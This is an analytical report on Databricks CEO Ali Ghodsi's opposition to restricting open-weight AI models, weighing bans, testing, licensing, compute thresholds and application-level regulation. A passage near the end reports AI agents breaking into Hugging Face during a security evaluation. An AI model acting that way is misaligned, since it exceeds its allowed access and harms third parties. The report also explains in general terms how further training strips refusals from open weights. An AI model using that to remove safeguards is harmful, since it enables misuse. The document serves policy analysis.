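# Ali Ghodsi on AI regulation and limits on open models

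## Ghodsi, Databricks and the dispute over open models

Ali Ghodsi is co-founder and chief executive of Databricks, an American company that sells software for storing and analysing corporate data and building AI with it. He opposes laws that would stop developers from publishing the weights of their AI models, the learned numbers that let anyone run and alter a model. In a November 2023 stage conversation, recorded in Newcomer's *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi & MosaicML Founder Naveen Rao Speak at Cerebral Valley* (2023), he called such proposals a "horrible, horrendous" idea that would "put a stop to all innovation". People also associate him with the broader view that governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

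Ghodsi's background is in distributed systems, the branch of computing that makes many machines work on one job. HumanX's *Ali Ghodsi*, a conference biography, lists a 2006 doctorate in the field from KTH in Sweden and an adjunct professorship at the University of California, Berkeley. According to an interview excerpt in CEOInterviews' *Ali Ghodsi*, he joined Berkeley's AMP Lab in 2009 and co-created Apache Spark, a program that spreads the processing of large datasets across many computers. Spark is fully open source, meaning anyone may read its code, change it and pass it on. Ghodsi credits Databricks' existence to the community of users and developers that grew around Spark.

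Ghodsi speaks on AI policy partly as an academic who gave his best-known work away and partly as the head of Databricks. TIME's *Ali Ghodsi* (2026) put the company's estimated value at $190 billion in August 2026, which made it the fourth most valuable private company in America.

### What publishing the weights means

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers called weights, billions of them in a modern model. Training adjusts the weights, which determine how the model behaves. In a September 2023 conversation with the investor Ben Horowitz, which Horowitz's firm a16z published, Ghodsi said the source code of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, was "like a couple pages". Horowitz objected that one needs the weights too, and Ghodsi answered that they had leaked.

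An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service, by sending questions over the internet and receiving answers. Casual users will hardly notice the difference, but it matters to people who want to do more than ask questions.

Anyone with a model's weights can run it privately. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) explains that firms run open-weight models on their own machines or in their own cloud accounts, so a bank or hospital need not send its records to an AI company. Ghodsi told Horowitz that large companies were "super freaked out" about the privacy and security of their data. Databricks' customers are mostly such companies.

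They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to make it better at a particular task. Some owners of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but they decide what data to accept and they keep the resulting weights. Fine-tuning an open-weight model requires nobody's approval, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that people can do it for almost any application.

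"Almost any" includes applications that the developer tried to prevent. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon, but this refusal behaviour is stored in the weights, and further training can weaken or remove it. The owner of a closed model can also filter questions and answers and close an abuser's account. Those defences run on the owner's servers and are not part of a downloaded model.

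A developer also cannot take back a release, because deleting the original does not remove the copies other people hold. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, has argued that developers who release weights lose the ability to revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A closed developer can still withdraw a model, which nobody could have done with LLaMA, and Anthropic did so in the summer of 2026. On June 12 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight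 Models* (2026).

Ghodsi usually says "open source" where this report would say "open weight". The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in a commentary on Anthropic's proposals, describes an open-weight release as one that makes the trained weights public without the full training code or the training data. That is enough to use and change a model, but not to rebuild it from scratch or see what went into it. Ghodsi applied "open source" to LLaMA in 2023. In a 2026 Bloomberg interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Ali Ghodsi on AI model costs*, he grouped Chinese models with "open source models" and described them as "absolutely dominating" when customers are free to choose. He nearly always means models with downloadable weights, so that is the safest reading. The looser term still affects the argument, because it gives these models some of the good reputation of projects like Spark, whose code anyone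 can inspect line by line, although nobody yet knows how to read a model's weights that way.

### The open models Databricks made

Databricks has published model weights itself, starting with Dolly in the spring of 2023. It made Dolly by fine-tuning open models from the research group EleutherAI to follow instructions. For the second version, it used about 15,000 examples that its employees wrote. Dolly was small and cheap, and Databricks built it largely to show that a company could make an instruction-following model without a frontier laboratory's budget.

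That same year Databricks paid $1.3 billion for MosaicML, a start-up that, according to Newcomer, had little revenue. In May 2023 MosaicML had released an open-weight model, MPT-7B, which had about 7 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. But its business was training models for other companies on those companies' data. Speaking to Horowitz, Ghodsi paraphrased the pitch as "You want to build your own LLM from scratch? Come to me."

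The MosaicML team then built DBRX, which Databricks released in March 2024. Databricks' *Introducing DBRX* describes a "mixture of experts" model with 132 billion weights. It contains 16 groups of weights, called experts, and uses four of them for a given input, so only 36 billion weights are active at a time. Databricks trained it on 12 trillion tokens of text and code, and the main work of building it took three months on 3,072 Nvidia H100 processors. Anyone could download the weights for free, but running such a model can be expensive. At two bytes per weight, DBRX takes up some 264 gigabytes, more than any single graphics processor of the time could hold.

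On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Databricks reported 73.7% for DBRX, against 70.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. That made it one of the best open models of its season and left it well behind the best closed ones. (Six months earlier Ghodsi had told Horowitz that all such benchmarks were "bullshit", and had singled out MMLU because its questions are on the web, where models can memorise them. In the launch press release, AAP's *Databricks Launches DBRX, A New Standard for Efficient Open Source Models*, his first reason for excitement was that DBRX beat other open models on benchmarks.)

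Databricks published DBRX's weights and had already made its training libraries open source. It described the training data in outline and released the model under its own license, the Databricks Open Model License, which NVIDIA cites on its page for the model. By the distinction above, DBRX was an open-weight model with some open-source parts, but Ghodsi's press release called it open source.

Databricks said in its DBRX announcement, "You should expect much more to come." It does not seem to have released a comparable open general-purpose model since. By August 2026, TIME was describing a business built on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Databricks earned money each time an agent used its platform to reach a company's data, according to TIME. By then the firm had also joined Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gives participants access to its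 most powerful closed models for cyber defence.

The change is less of a reversal than it looks. Databricks said in the DBRX announcement that it builds such models "to establish a process for our customers to train their own foundation models", so the open release was partly a demonstration of a service it sells. That demonstration was expensive, since a model's useful life was put at six months to perhaps a year in the Cerebral Valley conversation. Ghodsi had also told Horowitz in 2023 that whoever trains a really gigantic and really good model "typically will not have the incentive to release it". In the policy debate, Databricks first defended open weights as a company that published them, and later mainly as one that uses other developers' open models and sells access to them alongside closed ones.

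### The restrictions in dispute

"Restricting open models" covers measures of very different weight, and people on both sides slide from one to another.

Reporting duties are the mildest form of regulation, since they leave the developer free to publish its model. The developer only has to tell the government that it is training a large model and supply some details. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the US Commerce Department to develop such a rule for models above a certain level of computing power, and the department published its proposed requirements in September 2024, according to the policy institute CEPA.

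Testing before release is more demanding, because the developer or an outside body has to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities before the public gets it. Anthropic argued in July 2026 for required safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". Amodei's main worry there was biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defending against one takes years. Open-weight models are also harder to test than closed ones, since the tester has to consider what the model could do after someone else has fine-tuned away its refusals.

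In practice, the US government has so far exempted open-weight models from the pre-release review it set up in 2026. *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), an article on the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch, calls this a strange place to draw the line. An article in Tech Policy Press that August also argued against the exemption. It called banning open models "a terrible idea" but said developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights.

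Under licensing, a developer needs the state's permission to release a model. No US statute requires this. An executive order of June 2026 asked only for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. However, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the outcome as a licensing system in practice. The administration had not published the framework by October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

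Export controls are also licences, aimed at foreigners. The developer of a closed model can comply by checking who is logging in or, as in Anthropic's case, by shutting everybody out. For an open-weight model, the controls come close to a ban, because a developer cannot post a file on the public internet for Americans alone. The Biden administration recognised this problem in January 2025, when it wrote export rules for the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted published weights.

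Controls can also restrict Americans' use of foreign models. SiliconANGLE reports that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have barred US companies from using their models without a licence. In July 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that neither the listing nor a general ban on Chinese models had happened by October, and that Washington was relying on narrower steps such as keeping the models out of government purchasing.

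The strictest measure is a ban on publishing weights, perhaps only for models above some level of ability. Ghodsi attacked this idea in 2023, when, according to the Cerebral Valley discussion, "the anti open source camp" was winning in some countries. Fear of a ban returned in July 2026 after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Meta and even the closed-model makers OpenAI and Google, signed a letter asking the US government to leave open-weight models unrestricted, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, but said it had never advocated a ban.

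We can infer little about someone's views on the other measures from their opposition to a ban. Amodei, for example, rejects a ban but wants mandatory testing. Ghodsi also rejects a ban, but his words "horrible, horrendous" were about outlawing open models, so his position on reporting or testing needs separate evidence.

### Who carries the duty

All of these measures regulate models. They place duties or limits on developing or releasing a model, whatever people later use it for. Regulation of applications instead places duties or limits on particular uses, such as hiring, weapons or medical advice.

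A medical chatbot illustrates the difference between regulating models and regulating applications. A laboratory trains a general-purpose language model and publishes the weights, and a start-up fine-tunes the model on clinical records to build a chatbot that gives patients medical advice. If the law regulated models, the laboratory would be responsible for complying. It might have to test the model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, even if no patient ever used the chatbot. The start-up would be responsible if the law regulated applications instead. It would have to show that the advice is accurate enough, perhaps have a doctor involved, and answer for harm to patients. The same rules would apply if it had built the chatbot on a closed model, and the laboratory would have no duties unless it offered a medical application itself.

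Ghodsi's view of the industry fits the second arrangement fairly well. He told Horowitz that no single model would dominate every use and that a great deal more has to go into building "the doctor that you trust to cure you". If he is right, much of what makes a medical chatbot safe or unsafe happens after the laboratory releases the weights. The two kinds of regulation can also apply together, with the laboratory responsible for what the model can do and the start-up for what it tells patients. A law that covered only applications would make the start-up responsible for everything, including faults in weights it had no part in making.

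## Why Ghodsi opposes restricting open models

Ghodsi made his fullest known case for open models in a few minutes on stage, at the Cerebral Valley AI summit on November 15, 2023. Beside him sat Naveen Rao, co-founder of MosaicML. The host, the journalist Eric Newcomer, asked whether they were still "all in on open source". Between them the two men gave four reasons for opposing a ban:

1. Nobody understands why large models work, and researchers around the world will find out more than a couple of secretive companies will.
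2. It is unsafe to trust two or four companies with the problem, and by calling their own products dangerous those companies steer regulators towards rules against open models.
3. The advances behind today's models came from published research.
4. America does better if other countries build on its technology than if they build their own.

Ghodsi may not have given all four reasons himself, because the transcript Newcomer published has no speaker labels. In the accompanying summary, Newcomer credits Ghodsi with "horrible, horrendous" and with the point about understanding the models. The complaint about trusting a few companies is probably Ghodsi's too, since he had just objected to "two companies that have two secret models" in the passage where he said "horrible". Newcomer credits Rao with saying that people who claim to know what damage AI will do are "full of shit". The same speaker says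 that closing off models would cause the harm it was meant to prevent, and that "many minds" will work out how to improve them, so one of the best-known arguments for open models is Rao's in this conversation.

Newcomer does not attribute the remaining remarks, about published research and about other countries, either there or in a second version of the summary, *Cerebral Valley* (2023). The remark about other countries comes in the middle of an answer on President Biden's executive order. Ghodsi seems the likelier speaker, but this is guesswork. The remark about research comes straight after Rao's passage and could be either man's. The summaries may also misattribute some points, since they credit Rao with the argument that the cost of training holds off existential risk, which Ghodsi had made to Horowitz two months earlier in *AI Food Fights in the Enterprise* (2023). Neither man objected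 to any of the four points on stage, so the uncertainty matters more for quoting Ghodsi than for the argument itself.

### Who will find out how the models work

Ghodsi said that AI developers know how they built their models but not exactly why the models work. He agreed when Newcomer asked whether this was terrifying. People who want to restrict open models often start from the same ignorance, but Ghodsi concludes that as many researchers as possible should study why the models work and how to control them, because the problem is hard and safety depends on it.

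Weights matter for that kind of work because a researcher who can only send questions to a closed model sees just its answers. A researcher with the weights can also record what happens inside the model while it produces an answer, alter part of it, retrain it, and let a rival laboratory repeat the experiment on an identical copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) agree in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open weights allow more open research and testing. They include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, so support for this claim is not limited to industry.

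The same paper's findings on research results are less favorable to Ghodsi. Nearly three years after the summit, although open-weight models had been plentiful throughout, Casper and colleagues found only limited research on safety tools made for such models and listed 16 technical problems that remain open. Access to weights was evidently not enough to get that work done.

The most serious objection is that learning from a model takes years, but misuse can begin on the day of release. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, the maintainers fix it, and users install the new version because it is in their interest. An attacker who holds a model's weights has no reason to update. If a researcher discovers next year that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, the discovery will improve later models but won't change the copies people have already downloaded. According to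 Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the companies behind the July 2026 letter on open weights, including Databricks, concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that attackers are at least as likely to gain more than defenders, and that developers should test for this before release instead of assuming an answer.

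Researchers have made some progress on safeguards that survive in an open model. Developers add refusals late in training, which is why further training can remove them. Filtering removes dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing subject, which is harder than removing its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best safeguards added after training. Collecting good enough material for such an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert effort.

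That would put off a hobbyist, though probably not a government, and someone could still paste the missing knowledge into a prompt. *Deep Ignorance* concludes that managing the risks of open weights remains "fundamentally challenging", because those risks depend on the resources and aims of people outside the developer's control. Still, the result helps Ghodsi a little, since it means keeping weights secret is not the only way to make a model safer. But only the developer can filter the training data, and only before training, so even if thousands of outside researchers invented better filters, they could not apply them to a model they had downloaded.

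A developer could also give researchers access to a model's weights without publishing them, either by letting approved academics work on its own computers or by giving a copy to a public institute. This would address much of Ghodsi's concern about understanding the models, at far less risk. But the developer would choose the researchers and could drop those who embarrassed it, unless a law prevented this. The weights could also leak, as LLaMA's did even though Meta had offered them only to researchers who applied. Ghodsi told Horowitz that such leaks would keep happening. Keeping the weights on the developer's own machines would make leaks less likely but restrict researchers more.

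Ghodsi's account of universities points to a different obstacle. He told Horowitz that academics had been thrown out of a game they had invented because they "don't have GPUs" (the graphics processors used to train and run models) and lack the funding. Free weights spare a university the cost of training a model but not the cost of running it, which has grown a great deal. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Information. At two bytes each, they would fill 5.6 terabytes, about twenty times as much as Databricks' own DBRX, so fewer people can study such a model at full size than the phrase "many researchers" suggests.

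Ghodsi's argument is strong against the idea he attacked on stage, that governments should ban open language models "altogether", because a total ban would take away even the small, old models on which academics do much of their work. It is much weaker against a rule that restricted only the few most capable models. To make the case against such a rule, Ghodsi would have to show that researchers learn things from the newest models that they could not learn from slightly older ones, and that these things are worth the added risk. That may be true, since some abilities appear only in strong models, but he did not argue it.

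### Trusting two companies, or four

On stage Ghodsi mimicked the biggest AI companies addressing a regulator: "what I'm creating is super dangerous. So please regulate me." In his account, regulators believe them, the press repeats the warning, the public becomes afraid, and the result favours the companies that gave it. Horowitz had made the charge more bluntly in September, saying that providers of large models were asking governments to outlaw open source. When he asked whether they had a legitimate complaint, Ghodsi talked about LLaMA instead. Rao was more willing to name opponents. At the launch of DBRX in March 2024, he called it "hogwash" that the most powerful models should stay closed for safety. Capital Brief's *OpenAI rival Databricks says Sam Altman's open-source stance is 'hogwash'* attributes that position to Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

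A company can profit from a rule and still be right about the danger. If motive were enough to dismiss an argument, it would be enough to dismiss Ghodsi's too, because Databricks would clearly lose business under a ban on open models, though its sales of closed models would offset some of the loss. In July 2026 he told CNBC that customers' demand for open models through Unity AI Gateway, the Databricks service that connects them to various models, had left the company badly short of GPUs and in need of money to buy more, according to 钛媒体's *Databricks估值飙升1880亿美元，CEO：采用中国开源模型是AI成本控制关键一环* (2026).

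Events since 2023 give the steering theory mixed support. Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* describes the two leading closed-model companies lobbying together in 2026. They wanted lagging competitors such as Meta to undergo government reviews as well, and they raised alarms about Chinese open models. This is close to what Ghodsi described. Later that summer, however, OpenAI and Google signed the letter against restricting open weights. Both still depend on selling closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out, so one can doubt how much they meant it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on July 23 that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban (Fortune, 2026).

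Anthropic's experience is the hardest to reconcile with Ghodsi's argument. According to a Financial Times analysis in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), five in every 1,000 words that Anthropic and Amodei published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, about eight times OpenAI's rate. Critics accused the company of helping to bring about the June order that barred foreigners from its newest models. If the critics were right, warnings do influence regulators, as Ghodsi said, but these warnings led to restrictions on the company that issued them. The government's pre-release review did not cover open-weight models. So far the United States has restricted closed models more than open ones, roughly the reverse of what Ghodsi feared.

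His other worry, that a handful of firms would control a dangerous technology, applies even if nobody lobbies. Outsiders cannot easily check what a closed developer says about its own model. Governments could deal with some of this by inspecting those developers, without anyone publishing weights. Publishing weights also does less to spread power than it first appears, because somebody has to pay for the training. Databricks boasted in 2024 of training DBRX for $10 million. According to Newcomer's *DATABRICKS CEO ALI GHODSI*, Ghodsi admitted in June 2026 that the company had spent about $20 million on the cluster, of which only $4 million went on the run that produced the model. The rest went on idle machines, downtime and mistakes. If training is this wasteful for a firm that rich, strong open models will come from a few well-funded developers, and everyone else will depend on their willingness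 to keep publishing.

There is a good reply to this, though Ghodsi does not seem to have made it. A customer who depends on a closed model can lose it overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026, while one who has downloaded the weights keeps them whatever the developer or its government decides. Amodei worries that nobody can take back a released model, but that also protects the customer, and no policy can remove the danger without removing the protection.

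### Published research and published weights

Google researchers described the transformer, the network design underlying nearly all large language models, in a public paper in 2017. Someone at the summit cited it to argue that the big innovations came from open research, before companies began keeping their work to themselves around 2020.

The history is right, but it concerns published research rather than released weights. The transformer spread because people could read how it worked and train their own models. A law against releasing weights would not have stopped that paper from being published. A company can also release weights while saying little about how it made them. Casper and colleagues stress that a science of open-weight safety will need openness about research, methods and evaluations, "not just weights". The transformer example is therefore a reason to press developers for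 better papers.

A more relevant example was LLaMA, because people built directly on its weights. Ghodsi told Horowitz that without its release "we would be way further behind", and that both its size and its openness had mattered. Developers without the money to train a large model could take an existing one and look for cheaper ways to tune and run it. He expected their shortage of GPUs to push them towards more efficient methods, which would help everyone.

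That evidence supports the claim that a ban would slow one productive line of work, but not that it would "put a stop to all innovation". Closed laboratories kept inventing after they stopped publishing, and in September 2023 Ghodsi himself described proprietary models as "way ahead". A ban would hurt the people outside those laboratories.

### Whose technology other countries build on

Some people worried in 2023 that open releases gave American intellectual property away to foreign rivals. The reply at the summit was to ask whether it is better for every country to use your technology stack (the tools and components on which people build a product) or for each to build a proprietary one of its own. In other industries, the country whose technology becomes the standard sells the add-ons, trains the engineers and helps decide what comes next.

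However, rivals also gain, because a foreign laboratory can learn from an American open model this year and use the lessons in its own model the next. Downloading a model also does not make users depend on its maker the way a subscription or a supply of chips does. In his July 2026 statement, Amodei's main fear about China was military superiority and repression, and he thought it "irrelevant" to this whether the models were open. The measure he put first was to withhold chips, over which the United States has leverage.

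Keeping weights secret gives only limited protection, which supports Ghodsi's position. He had pointed out to Horowitz that a developer can train a new model on an existing model's outputs without access to its weights, a technique called distillation. Amodei says that industrial-scale distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks AI models, thinks distillation matters less, and told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the idea that Chinese developers advance simply by copying. Neither account gives much reason to think that a ban on American open weights would have held China back, since Amodei's implies that China learned largely from closed American models and Angelopoulos's that it learned to do the work itself.

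### "Absolutely dominating"

According to TBPN Digest's (2025) summary of a December 2025 interview, Ghodsi said that American start-ups were already distilling Chinese open models into products with American branding, and that few people admitted it publicly. He thought Chinese laboratories, particularly the makers of Alibaba's Qwen models, were turning language models into a commodity. He made the "absolutely dominating" remark to Bloomberg on June 5, 2026.

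His reason was price. "Would you want to pay $30 million or $1 million?" he asked, according to CEOInterviews, and he imagined the customer accepting a Chinese model with "Okay, fine." That thirty-to-one ratio is higher than in at least one published comparison. Digital Today reported in May that the same task cost $544 on the cheapest Chinese model and almost nine times as much on Claude, still a very large gap for a company running millions of tasks. Digital Today also quotes Ghodsi on the "advisor model", in which firms use a cheap open model by default and turn to OpenAI or Anthropic only for what it cannot solve. If his customers work this way, open models may handle most tasks while closed models handle the hardest. He gave no figures for either share, and he sells in the market he was describing.

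The quality of open models soon became part of his case too. Kimi K3, made by the Beijing start-up Moonshot (Fortune, 2026), came out in July and topped Arena's coding leaderboard, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, according to The Information. Ghodsi called the release a "game changer", according to 钛媒体. In 2023, he had told Horowitz that open source usually lags behind proprietary technology and that it would be "game-changing" if it ever pulled ahead. Databricks soon began selling access to K3, initially from servers in the United States.

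These developments bear out part of what Ghodsi said in 2023. Customers did want open models, and when American companies did not supply the best ones, Chinese companies did. Andy Konwinski, another Databricks co-founder, has warned that the United States must embrace open source or fall behind China, according to Villpress' *Databricks Co-Founder Warns U.S. to Embrace Open Source or Lose AI Race*. Ghodsi's own remarks from 2025 and 2026, by contrast, are mostly about cost.

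The 2023 argument took an American lead for granted, but that lead has since disappeared, at least in open models, without any ban. American developers were free to publish their strongest models throughout and mostly chose not to. Ghodsi had told Horowitz to expect this because they had no incentive to publish them. If he was right about the incentive, keeping open models legal would never have been enough to get everyone else to build their products on American technology. Someone would also have had to pay for the models, and Databricks seems to have decided after DBRX that it would not.

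"Okay, fine" is also in tension with the earlier argument. If a country gains real influence when others build on its models, then American companies that build on Kimi and Qwen are giving that influence to China, and Ghodsi should be worried about what he is selling. Another reasonable view, probably the one Databricks' customers take, is that a model's origin hardly matters once an American firm has the weights and runs them on American servers. But if so, the United States would have gained equally little from other countries' use of American weights, and the fourth reason for opposing a ban is much weaker.

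A narrower argument still holds, which is that an American law against publishing weights would bind American developers but not Moonshot, so customers who wanted an open model would have even fewer American ones to choose from. Barring those customers from Chinese models too would do little to prevent misuse because, as Amodei says, the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei accepts that even the remedy he prefers, mandatory testing, would have to be global to work, and that the Chinese government would have to agree to it.

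## Regulating applications rather than models

Governments could regulate what people do with models rather than the models themselves. Ghodsi has said very little about this policy, though people often link it to him. Near the end of the Cerebral Valley conversation, one of the two men named disinformation and robot safety as the real threats today. The other brought up "putting these AIs into weaponry", and the exchange ended with "Maybe we should regulate that, right?" In his summary, Newcomer attributes the comment about disinformation and robot safety to Rao, so the remark about weapons was probably Ghodsi's.

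That is a "maybe" about a single use of AI, and Ghodsi does not seem to have argued publicly for the general principle. Another passage from the same conversation is consistent with the principle, though. One of the men said that some mistakes are acceptable in a writing assistant but not in a company's systems, and that nobody should yet "turn loose one of these systems on mission critical outputs". They then discussed a feature of Databricks' own product that lets a user ask a question in plain English and click a box to see the database query behind the answer. A colleague can then check the query before the figure goes to the board. Databricks had put the safeguard where people use the model, but a company can do that without wanting the law to regulate AI at the same point.

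His opposition to a ban doesn't settle the question either. One of the two men (probably Rao) welcomed the emphasis on transparency in President Biden's executive order and the role it gave to NIST, the US standards agency. So at least one of them was comfortable with some regulation of models.

### Stoica's case against testing first

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded Databricks with Ghodsi and is its executive chairman, makes the argument more fully. Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, responded to reports that the Trump administration might bring back pre-release testing of models. He thinks such testing is misdirected because it examines what a system can do instead of what it does.

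His reasoning starts from how general these systems are. Before certifying one as safe, a regulator would have to foresee every harmful task users might set it, every tool it might use and every setting it might work in. Stoica calls this "practically impossible", and asks how anyone could predict what a system would do with a tool that did not exist when the system was certified. Suppose a laboratory tests a model in March that can only write text, and in June a customer connects it to the company's payment system. The March results would be little help in predicting whether a forged invoice will fool it.

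Stoica wants independent assessors to keep evaluating systems after release, under what he calls an AI Safety Management System. Tests before release would remain as a baseline. Duties would grow with a system's impact, autonomy and the number of people exposed to it. Companies that monitored their systems honestly, disclosed incidents and fixed them quickly would get some legal protection. Anything illegal for a human would stay illegal when an AI did it or helped with it, and regulation would go no further than that.

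Stoica's approach overlaps with regulating applications but isn't the same policy, because he mainly distinguishes checks before release from checks after it. His first example of the mistaken approach is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of "high-risk" systems to document the systems' accuracy and robustness for an intended purpose before selling them. Rules tied to an intended purpose already regulate applications, and Stoica objects to them because they apply too early. In the case of the medical chatbot, a European-style rule would require the start-up to document the chatbot's accuracy and robustness before launch, whereas Stoica would put more weight on monitoring what happened to patients afterwards.

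His comparison with people is weaker than it looks. We don't lock people up because they could commit a crime, but we do stop most people from buying explosives or keeping dangerous viruses, whatever they intend. Stoica's own examples of well-regulated human activity include driving and medicine, where the state requires a qualification before anyone starts. He accepts this, which is why he keeps testing as a baseline, but much of the disagreement is then about how demanding that baseline should be, and he gives no standard for it.

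Open-weight models raise a further difficulty. Their developers can neither monitor nor repair the copies on other people's machines, so Stoica's protection for companies that do both would be of little use to them. He says that continuous evaluation must not burden open-source developers unfairly. The obvious way to arrange this is to put the duty on whoever runs the model, as a law on applications would, but Stoica doesn't say who should carry it. (He also co-founded and chairs Arena, the company that ranks AI models, and a law requiring constant independent evaluation would presumably be good for that business.)

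### Drawing a line at 10²⁶

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is an example of regulating models. It set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which developers had to report on their training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests, whatever the model was for. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

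The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude but convenient measure of its danger. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and models have tended to become more capable as developers use more of it. A threshold based on computation also exempts nearly everyone who isn't training a very large model.

Databricks' own DBRX shows how high the line was. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the number of active weights times the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much work again. DBRX has 36 billion active weights and Databricks trained it on 12 trillion tokens:

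6 × (36 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is some 39 times below the threshold. Even counting all 132 billion weights, which overstates the work because most of them sit idle for any given token, the result would be about ten times below. An Nvidia H100 processor performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so Databricks' 3,072 of them would have needed more than a year of flawless running to reach 10²⁶. The best open model Databricks ever made would have owed the government no report under this rule. (It would also have been under the EU's later line, which is ten times lower.)

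One of the men at Cerebral Valley, again probably Rao, opposed the threshold anyway. He complained that "something that was really big a year ago is really not that big anymore", and asked what precision the threshold assumed, meaning how many digits the computer keeps for each number. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second if it keeps fewer digits, but the order counted all operations equally, whatever their precision. He conceded that the rule was "kind of soft" and that the limit was high enough for a year or two, but he expected it to look silly in five years and wondered whether changing it would take a committee and a year.

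He was right that the number would become outdated. The order's drafters knew this, since they told the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly, which would not have required an act of Congress. The point about precision is fair but minor, because a factor of two hardly matters when DBRX is 39 times below the threshold and MosaicML's earlier MPT-7B is more than 2,000 times below it.

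Ghodsi worried that ordinary models would grow past a fixed compute threshold and their developers would face pointless paperwork. He didn't mention that a dangerous model may also fall below the threshold, because developers find ways to get more ability out of the same computation and can distil a strong model into one that needs less. Testing what models can do would address this, but it is more intrusive than counting operations and would probably reach more developers. The problems with compute thresholds therefore don't by themselves justify regulating applications, and may instead justify regulating models by a better measure.

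### Harms without an application

Stoica's main premise is also a problem for regulating applications. If no regulator can foresee every use of a general-purpose model, no legislature can write a rule for each one. The same weights can tutor a child, screen job applicants and write malicious software, and people will find new uses that no one has anticipated.

Rules for applications work best where an identifiable organisation offers the application. A hospital or a bank has an address, a licence it could lose and money to pay damages. Somebody who downloads a model to write malicious software has usually taken care to avoid being held responsible in these ways. Stoica would answer that such misuse is already illegal, which is true, and for most harms that may be enough. Existing law covers fraud committed with AI, for example, and we have never expected the police to prevent all fraud. But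 existing law is not enough for something like an engineered pandemic, because a conviction afterwards would do little to make up for the harm, and the help would have come from an ability in the model that no regulated business had offered as a service.

AI systems can also cause harm that no user asked for. In what the investment firm a16z calls the OpenAI Hugging Face hacking incident, a large group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. A law listing regulated applications would not have covered the break-in, because the agents were being tested and were not part of an application. Stoica's principle would cover it, since breaking into another company's computers is illegal for humans, but only after it had happened. The incident is also a problem for supporters of testing, because the agents did the damage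 while OpenAI was evaluating them. A duty to test therefore has to come with a duty to contain the systems being tested.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic reaches the opposite conclusion from Stoica. He wants governments to be able to stop dangerous AI systems, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (Wheatley, 2026). Officials with this power would delay some harmless models and misjudge others, and small developers would find the process harder than large ones. Whether the power is still justified depends mostly on how likely very large, irreversible harms are. If AI mainly produces bad medical advice and biased hiring, courts and regulators can correct mistakes as they appear, and blocking models in advance isn't justified. But waiting for harm is the worse policy if there is a serious chance of a catastrophe. Anyone who wants to regulate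 only applications therefore needs to estimate the danger, as Ghodsi has done.

### From "protected right now" to "close to zero"

At Cerebral Valley in 2023, Newcomer mentioned that Amodei had put the chance of something really bad happening at about 20% and asked whether the two men agreed. One called the number "completely random", and the other said it was "way, way overcalling it". The first speaker said he rated the risk a little higher than his colleague did, then argued that people were safe for the time being. He was probably Ghodsi, who had already made the same argument to Horowitz.

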